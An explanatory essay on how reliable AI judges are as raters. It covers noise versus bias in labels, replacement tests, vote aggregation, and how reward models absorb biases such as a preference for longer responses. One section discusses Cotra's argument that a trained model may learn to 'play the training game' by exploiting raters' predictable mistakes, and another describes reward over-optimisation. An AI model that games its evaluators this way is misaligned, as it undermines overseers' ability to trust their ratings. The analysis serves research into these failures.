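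The pattern of an AI judge's apparent errors can sometimes show whether they come from noise in the human labels or from the judge itself. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) explains that noisy human labels should scatter these errors above and below the label and cause more of them where the raters were split. On ELLIPSE, a set of essays by English learners, 99.5% of one judge's errors were scores below the human label. On a set of long answers rated for factuality, the same judge matched the label on 17.4% of the 23 pairs where the raters were unanimous and on 46.3% of the 95 where they were split. Noisy human labels can't easily explain either pattern. The paper's evidence on most other datasets is weaker, partly because a judge that uses fewer levels of a scale than the raters can seem too harsh when most labels are at the top.

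Another way to rule out human noise is to use more raters. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated responses to check two language-model judges that run on a user's own computer. The average correlation between two people's ratings was 0.967, so human inconsistency can't explain large disagreements with the judges. Agreement that high is unusual, and the responses may have differed widely in quality, which raises correlations as it does the reliability coefficients described earlier.

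The claim that models are steadier but more biased is therefore only partly true. Strong judges at temperature zero change fewer than 10% of their verdicts when repeated, so they are almost certainly steadier than the ten people who changed about a third of their preferences after three days. But Haldar and Hockenmaier's most consistent judge changed 26% to 39% of its verdicts between sampled runs, about the same as those people. The evidence that models are more biased is strong for ELLIPSE but weak for AlpacaFarm, because it depends on the task and on whose opinion serves as the reference.

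Few studies run all the tests on both people and models over the same items. Each person would have to judge every pair several times, in both orders, with reworded instructions and edited responses. This is difficult because people get tired, remember their earlier answers and cost money. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) had every AI judge score every essay repeatedly, in over 110,000 calls, and describes this design as impossible with human raters. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) recruited 75 crowdworkers for each bias it tested, including order, but split them into groups of three, and the three people in each group judged the same 30 pairs. Their disagreement on a pair mixes differences between people with each person's own inconsistency.

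### Can a model take a rater's place?

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a statistical test for whether a model can replace a human rater. It needs at least three people who have labelled some of the same items. The researcher leaves out one person at a time and checks, item by item, whether the model or that person agrees better with the others. The model beats that person if

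$$\rho^f > \rho^h - \varepsilon$$

by a statistically significant margin. Here $\rho^f$ is the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the person, $\rho^h$ is the share on which the person does at least as well as the model, and $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for the model's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ at 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. The model passes if it beats at least half of the people.

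The researchers tested six models on ten datasets. On MT-Bench, no model passed the test without worked examples, although GPT-4o matched the majority label 68% of the time and two experts agreed with each other 66% of the time. Each pair had been labelled by only two experts on average, so after leaving one out, there was usually only one label left to compare with. Testing more pairs didn't change the result. The researchers point out that any judge will find it hard to pass when people disagree a lot. On SummEval, all six models failed at first, but two usually passed after the researchers added four worked examples to the models' instructions.

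*ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) is a newer version that doesn't require the same people to label every item. The test repeatedly draws at least three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label and measures whether agreement within the group falls. By default, disagreement may rise by up to 10% of its level among the humans, so if their alpha is 0.5, the mixed group's alpha may fall to 0.45. The researchers recommend the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2, because below that there is little shared judgment for a model to match.

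Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. With step-by-step reasoning, the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset (35.3%). When each judge used the best of five prompting methods, they passed in 95 (47.3%), though choosing the best of five gives a judge more chances to pass by luck. The results depended mainly on the dataset.

Earlier studies also found that the comparison between human and AI raters varies with the task. Bavaresco (2025) reports that 11 models differed widely in how well they reproduced human labels on 20 datasets, depending on what people were judging, how expert those people were and whether a person or a model had written the text. Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, compared human annotators and a system of several AI annotators against the same kind of reference, domain experts' verdicts. The humans matched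 the experts about 70% of the time and the AI system about 64%.

These replacement tests measure agreement, so they can't separate random from systematic error. The steady judge in the earlier example, which is always wrong on the same 20% of pairs, agrees with people as often as another person would, so it could pass. Passing supports replacing one of three human votes with the judge's, but not all three, because then no human votes would be left to outvote its errors.

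Omar and colleagues also warn that a model can pass while disagreeing with a minority of the raters, because the test draws its human labels from the whole pool. They suggest running the test separately for each known group of raters, such as each age group.

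## What averaging removes and what a trained model learns

Repeating a call reduces call noise, and showing each pair in both orders cancels position bias. Using several wordings or judges reduces the errors that differ between them. None of these steps removes a bias towards longer responses that every verdict shares, and a model trained on the labels can learn that bias.

### How much repeated votes add

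Suppose a judge is right in 80% of its calls. If every call had the same independent 20% chance of error, the majority of five calls would be right 94.2% of the time. Majority voting helps real judges far less, because they are almost always right on some pairs and almost always wrong on others.

Yang and colleagues describe this with an error correlation, $\rho$. It is 0 when calls on the same pair err independently and 1 when they are all right or all wrong together. In their model, each pair has its own probability $h$ that a call is correct. If $a$ is the judge's overall accuracy, $h$ varies between pairs as

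$$h \sim \text{Beta}\big(as,\ (1-a)s\big), \qquad s = \frac{1}{\rho} - 1$$

A high $\rho$ pushes $h$ close to 0 or 1 on most pairs. For a judge with an accuracy of 80%, the model gives these results:

| Votes per pair | Accuracy of the majority, $\rho = 0$ | Accuracy of the majority, $\rho = 0.7$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 80.5% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 80.7% |

The repeat disagreement of such a judge is $2a(1-a)(1-\rho)$, or 9.6% when $\rho$ is 0.7. Although its verdict changes fairly often, taking five votes raises its accuracy by less than one percentage point.

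Yang and colleagues ran juries of repeated calls at a temperature of 0.7. On LLMBar, $\rho$ was between 0.944 and 0.972 for the Qwen3 judges and between 0.664 and 0.706 for the MiniMax judges. The accuracy of the smallest Qwen3 model rose from 46.3% with one vote to 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Across all juries, a formula that assumes independent errors typically missed the real accuracy by 0.078 on LLMBar and 0.093 on PandaLM, a set of human preferences, while the formula with $\rho$ missed by 0.008 and 0.004. Yagubyan's vote-count curve rose slowly for the same reason.

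### Both orders and several wordings

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), an early comparison of AI and human labels for training, reduced position bias by showing the judge each pair in both orders and averaging the two preference distributions. If the judge in the earlier example gave response 1 probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 in the two orders, its label would be 0.75. This keeps more information than declaring a tie whenever the two orders disagree. But if a judge always picks the response shown first, averaging removes the bias by giving every pair a label of 0.5, so the labels contain no preferences for a model to learn.

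Zheng and colleagues also mention an alternative that takes fewer calls, which is to judge each pair once in a random order. A reward model is given only the responses, so it can't predict which one came first, and position bias becomes random label error. Dubois and colleagues randomised the order in AlpacaFarm because their simulated raters often preferred the first response.

Another option is to change the judge. Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023), in *JudgeLM*, argue that declaring a tie when swapping the answers changes the verdict doesn't make the judge more reliable. They trained a small judge on GPT-4's verdicts and added a copy of each example with the answers reversed. The judge's consistency under swapping rose from 73.45% to 78.89%, but its agreement with GPT-4 rose only from 75.87% to 76.51%.

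Averaging over wordings works in the same way as averaging over orders. With four calls to spend on a pair, a developer can use two wordings in both orders or four wordings with two in each order. Both plans cancel the order component. Feng and colleagues show that the second plan changes the variance of the averaged verdict by

$$\frac{K}{4(K-1)}\left(U_{\text{interaction}} - U_{\text{wording}}\right)$$

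where $K$ is the number of wordings available. For GPT-OSS-120B on LLMBar, where the wording component was 0.009 and the interaction 0.003, four wordings would lower the variance by about 0.002. In ten settings, the choice between the two plans changed accuracy by less than two percentage points.

Doubling the number of calls can show whether the disagreement left after averaging is random or systematic. Feng and colleagues tried this with two published methods for combining verdicts. With PGED, which combines preferences from several evaluators, disagreement between verdicts under different wordings fell from 18.3% to 11.0% when the calls doubled, so most of it was call noise. With TrustJudge, which combines the judge's probabilities from both orders, the remaining disagreement barely changed, so it was mostly systematic.

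### When the votes split evenly

Feng and colleagues also tested how using four votes affects the final label. For each group, they drew two wordings and ran each in both orders. Under their strict rule, a response wins only if it gets more votes than any other outcome, and otherwise the pair gets no label. Their rule extends the tie rule of Zheng and colleagues.

When Feng and colleagues lowered Qwen's temperature from 1 to 0, the share of groups that split two to two rose from 19.06% to 38.75%. The cause was position bias. In 905 of the 929 even splits at temperature 0, Qwen chose whichever response was shown first in all four calls. Gemma's order component hardly changed with temperature, and its even splits rose only from 6.88% to 7.81%.

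The effect of the lower temperature on Qwen's accuracy depends on what happens to the even splits. Under the strict rule, accuracy fell by 1.88 percentage points. If a fair coin settles each even split instead, accuracy on the same votes rose by 7.97 points. The coin is right half the time, so

$$\text{accuracy with the coin} = \text{accuracy under the strict rule} + \tfrac{1}{2} \times \text{share of even splits}$$

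and the gap of 9.84 points is half the rise in even splits. The interval for this gap runs from 1.68 to 18.01 points, while the intervals for the two accuracy changes both include zero. Over 240 pairs in later tests, the gain with the coin was smaller but clearer, at 2.88 points (1.02 to 4.73).

The coin adds no information about any pair. It replaces missing labels with labels that are right half the time, and whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful a missing label is. In the earlier example of a judge that is right 60% of the time, the strict rule turns a strong position bias into missing labels, which rise from 34.6% of pairs to 64%. Correct labels fall from 47.5% to 36%, and wrong labels fall from 17.9% to zero.

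For Qwen, the lower temperature reduced wrong labels by 12.81 points and raised missing labels by 14.69. If a wrong label counts as a loss of 1 and a missing one as a loss of $c$, the average loss changes by $-0.128 + 0.147c$. It falls whenever $c$ is below 0.87, though the data establish a reduction only for $c$ below 0.165. A developer who can easily replace a missing pair with a new one should probably use the strict rule.

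Feng and colleagues also compared four votes with a single call on 120 new pairs. Under the strict rule, voting was often less accurate, because it produced ties where a single call would have named a winner. When they used a judge's earlier measurements to choose between the two strategies, the chosen strategy was on average 5.89 points more accurate than the other across five settings they had specified in advance.

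### Panels of judges

The accuracy of a panel's majority vote depends much more on how often its members make the same mistakes than on the size of the panel. Suppose three judges are each wrong on 20% of pairs. If they are wrong on the same pairs, their majority is right 80% of the time, the same as a single judge. If their errors are independent, it is right 89.6% of the time. If no two of them are ever wrong on the same pair, it is always right.

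In CyclicJudge, the method of Zhu and colleagues, judges take turns, so each answer gets one score and every judge scores the same number of answers. The judges' offsets then cancel in the average, and this takes no more scoring than using a single judge. With five scores per question, taking turns cut the variance of a chatbot's average score by about 30–35% compared with choosing a judge at random each time.

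When the small model Qwen 2.5 7B was the only judge, it ranked its own answers first, with an average of 8.02 against 7.91 for GPT-5.2's. The consensus of the other judges was that Qwen was the weakest of the three chatbots. A judge's offset could differ by up to 1.7 points between chatbots, so comparing chatbots didn't cancel out the judge's strictness.

Taking turns can't remove a bias that the whole panel shares, because Zhu and colleagues measure each offset from the panel's average. Soumik's five judges all preferred markdown to some degree, so having them take turns would have kept most of that preference. Taking turns also balances only the totals. Each training label still carries the bias of the judge that produced it, and if one judge in five prefers longer responses, the whole dataset has a fifth of that judge's bias.

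Yang and colleagues also tried juries of judges from different model families, all with the same instructions. These juries were less accurate than they would have been if the judges' errors were independent, so mixing families doesn't guarantee that judges make different mistakes.

### Two datasets with 20% wrong labels

Suppose two datasets each have wrong labels on 20% of their pairs. In both, the better response is also the longer one on 80% of pairs. In the first dataset, the wrong labels fall at random. In the second, the labels always favor the longer response, so they are wrong on the 20% of pairs where the longer response is worse.

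The table shows how often two simple reward models would match the labels on new pairs from each dataset.

| Reward model | Labels wrong at random | Labels follow length |
|---|---|---|
| Always prefers the better response | 80% | 80% |
| Always prefers the longer response | 68% | 100% |

With random errors, no reward model can match more than 80% of the labels on new pairs, because nothing in the responses shows which labels are wrong. The best it can do is track quality. With the length errors, a model that tracks quality scores 20 points lower than one that follows the length rule. Training will therefore favour that rule, which a model can follow without representing quality.

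Extra votes would distinguish the two datasets if the random errors were call noise. Taking the majority of five votes would reduce the first dataset's error rate from 20% to about 6%, while the second dataset would still be wrong on 20% of its pairs.

Developers usually check a reward model by how well it predicts labels held back from training. By that measure, the second reward model would look perfect and the first mediocre. The check would reveal the length rule only if the held-back labels came from a source without the same bias.

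Most real biases are weaker than a rule that the longer response always wins. Suppose the longer response is worse on 30% of pairs, and the judge wrongly prefers it on two thirds of those. Again 20% of labels are wrong, but always picking the longer response matches 90% of the labels, while always picking the better one matches 80%. If the longer response is worse on half the pairs and the judge errs on 40% of those, the error rate is still 20%, but picking the better response matches 80% of the labels and picking the longer one matches only 70%. A reward model matches more labels by learning the bias only when the judge is wrong more often than right on some recognisable group of pairs. Otherwise, the model should still rank the better response first, but by a smaller margin when that response is shorter.

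### Why predictable mistakes matter more

Ajeya Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), considers a powerful model that a company trains with human feedback on many kinds of tasks. She expects it to learn to "play the training game", which means working out what earns a high rating and doing it, even where the raters are mistaken. In the length example, a system that gives the better response gets the raters' approval 80% of the time, while one that predicts their mistakes gets it every time. Each round of training therefore strengthens whatever led the system to predict the mistakes.

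The argument depends on the raters' mistakes being predictable. If the raters made just as many errors but at random, a system that studied them would match only 80% of their verdicts, the same as a system that aimed for quality. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) relies on the same premise, that raters' errors are regular enough to learn.

Neural networks can learn from data with many wrong labels, but only if the correct label is at least slightly more common than any particular wrong one. Under that condition, a network can learn to recognise handwritten digits from data with twenty random labels for every correct one. A judge with a strong length bias breaks the condition on pairs where the longer response is worse, because it labels most of those pairs wrongly.

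The example supports only the first part of Cotra's argument. A regression with length as its only input would learn the length rule without any model of the raters or any intention to mislead them. Her claim that a system would come to understand its raters and deliberately exploit them needs other evidence.

A trained model may find an AI judge's labels more predictable than people's. With one set of instructions at temperature zero, a judge's verdict is close to a fixed function of the text it receives, so a large enough reward model could in principle reproduce most of the judge's errors. Labels from a crowd of people also reflect differences between raters, which can't be predicted from the responses. Dubois and colleagues observed that a reward model could very easily imitate a single simulated rater because that rater's labels varied so little.

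### Experiments with corrupted labels

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced a growing share of a training set's labels with arbitrary ones and tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench. Accuracy was 0.804 with 25% of the labels replaced, 0.757 with 50% and 0.722 with 75%. It fell to 0.532, close to chance, only when all were replaced. Arbitrary labels are sometimes right, so the share of wrong labels was lower than these percentages.

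The researchers also applied a systematic error, a consistent shift in how raters use the rating scale, and it barely changed the results. Systematic errors therefore do not always do much harm. A shift in the scale probably does not favour any particular kind of response, whereas a bias towards longer responses gives the reward model a feature to learn.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) calculates what a small lean of the harmful kind would do. Its subject is human raters whose verdicts shift with their state at the time. If a share $f$ of the labels comes from raters in the altered state, and that state raises the probability of choosing a certain kind of response by $\delta$, the overall probability rises by $f\delta$. In the paper's example it goes from 0.50 to 0.53. A reward model that fits these labels exactly will score that kind of response higher by

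$$\ln\frac{0.53}{0.47} = 0.12$$

The bonus is negligible for one pair, but the chatbot trains against the reward model over many thousands of responses, and the same bonus is available every time. This is a calculation, not a measurement of trained models.

AlpacaFarm provides some evidence from real training, though it doesn't isolate the bias. Both its human and its simulated raters tended to prefer longer responses. The starting model's answers averaged 278 characters. Generating 16 answers and keeping the one with the highest reward raised the average to 570, and reinforcement learning raised it to about 640. Answers became longer with both human and simulated labels. Some of the extra length was probably useful, because people also preferred the trained models' answers overall. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023) warns that AI labels with a verbosity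 bias can lead to answers much longer than the question needs.

None of these experiments flips the same share of labels at random in one run and by length in another, so the comparison at equal error rates still rests on the arithmetic. AI labels have been useful despite their bias. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes them as a substitute for the human probability of preferring each response, so any bias in them affects what the model learns. It still concludes that AI labels can match human ones for summarisation and dialogue at a much lower cost.

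### What random errors cost

Random errors can make a reward model less confident without changing which response it prefers. Suppose people prefer a response 95% of the time, but random reversals of 20% of the labels lower its recorded share to 77%. A reward model that fits these labels will still rank the better response first, but the gap between the two scores shrinks from 2.94 to 1.21. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) flipped labels at random and found that, up to a threshold, reward models stayed as accurate but became less confident.

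Smaller gaps are harder to detect, so random errors also cost data. If a fraction $f$ of labels is reversed, the difference that the labels reveal shrinks by a factor of $1-2f$, and a developer needs at least

$$\frac{1}{(1-2f)^2}$$

times as many labels for the same precision. That is 1.6 times as many at an error rate of 10%, 2.8 times at 20% and four times at 25%. More labels make up for random errors in this way, but they only make a reward model more certain of a length rule.

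AlpacaFarm's training runs show the effect of label noise without the extra data. Dubois and colleagues flipped 25% of the simulated labels by replacing half of them with coin tosses. They then generated $n$ answers per question, kept the one with the highest reward, and measured its win rate as $n$ grew. When 0% or 17.5% of labels were flipped, the win rate kept rising. At 25% or 35%, it rose and then fell, because with more answers to choose from, the one with the highest reward was more often one that the reward model overrated. Label noise caused most of this over-optimisation, and adding the pool of 13 different raters increased it somewhat.

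The reward model's mistakes in these runs began as random errors in the labels. After training, though, the reward model always gives the same answer the same score, so its mistakes are systematic for the chatbot, which can learn to exploit them.

In a separate test, people compared the answers of models trained on different labels with those of an older OpenAI model, Davinci003.

| Labels used in reinforcement learning | Win rate in human judgments |
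|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 44% |
| Simulated raters with 25% of labels flipped | 43% |
| One GPT-4 prompt at temperature zero | 50% |
| People | 55% |

The noisy simulated labels produced no improvement, while the consistent GPT-4 labels produced a six-point gain. Some of the difference may come from GPT-4 being a better judge than the weaker models in the pool. The human labels were nearly as noisy as the simulated ones but gave the best result. But people also did the final judging, so any bias the raters shared with the evaluators counted in the model's favour.

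Dubois and colleagues left the random flips out of AlpacaFarm's evaluations, because flips don't change which model is ahead.

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) found that, in simulated control tasks, giving the reward model irrelevant features as well as noisy preferences reduced performance much more than expected from noise alone. Adding more noisy data even seemed to make performance worse. The rewards learned from noisy labels were closer to the true reward on the training data than those learned from clean labels, but further from it in the situations the trained system went on to visit. A test on data like the training set would therefore have favoured the wrong reward model.

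Reward models can also be averaged. Yan and colleagues built a toy problem with eight prompts and eight responses. A perfect annotator supplied every label, but the reward model was still flawed because the labels covered so few combinations of prompt and response. They then trained three more reward models from different random starting points and optimized the system to score well under both the original and whichever of the three gave the lowest score. The system found the best policy. Reward models that differ only by chance make different random errors. But if they had all learned from the same labels to reward length, even the lowest of their scores would favor longer responses.

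### Filtering out the noise

Developers can also try to remove random errors from the labels before training. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) tested the effect of ambiguous pairs by giving 10% to 80% of the pairs in a simulated dataset a nearly even chance of either label. Based on the results, it recommends using clear pairs and possibly filtering out ambiguous ones.

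Real errors are probably more forgiving than that. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) simulates raters who make more mistakes when two responses are close in quality, with a probability of a correct label of

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,\Delta r}}$$

where $\Delta r$ is the difference in quality and $\beta$ here stands for the rater's care, not for position bias. At a $\beta$ of 1, the label is correct 62% of the time when the difference is 0.5 and 95% of the time when it is 3. Call noise in AI judges also gathers in close comparisons. Most of these mistakes are between responses of similar quality, and a reward model can learn from them, because frequent reversals show that the responses are close.

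*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) looked for wrong labels by measuring how strongly reward models preferred the labelled winner of each pair. The 20% of pairs with the weakest preference made the final reward model worse, and reversing their labels improved it. But a model trained on the pairs with the strongest preferences fitted them almost immediately by learning surface patterns. The strict voting rule has a similar side effect, because it drops mostly close pairs. In Feng and colleagues' experiment, lowering the temperature raised even splits by 36.8 points on close pairs and by 0.7 points on clear ones.

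A filter that removes labels inconsistent with the rest of the dataset works on random errors. But when the AI labeler favors longer responses, thousands of labels are wrong for the same reason. Reward models trained on that dataset would also strongly prefer longer responses, so the filter would keep those labels.
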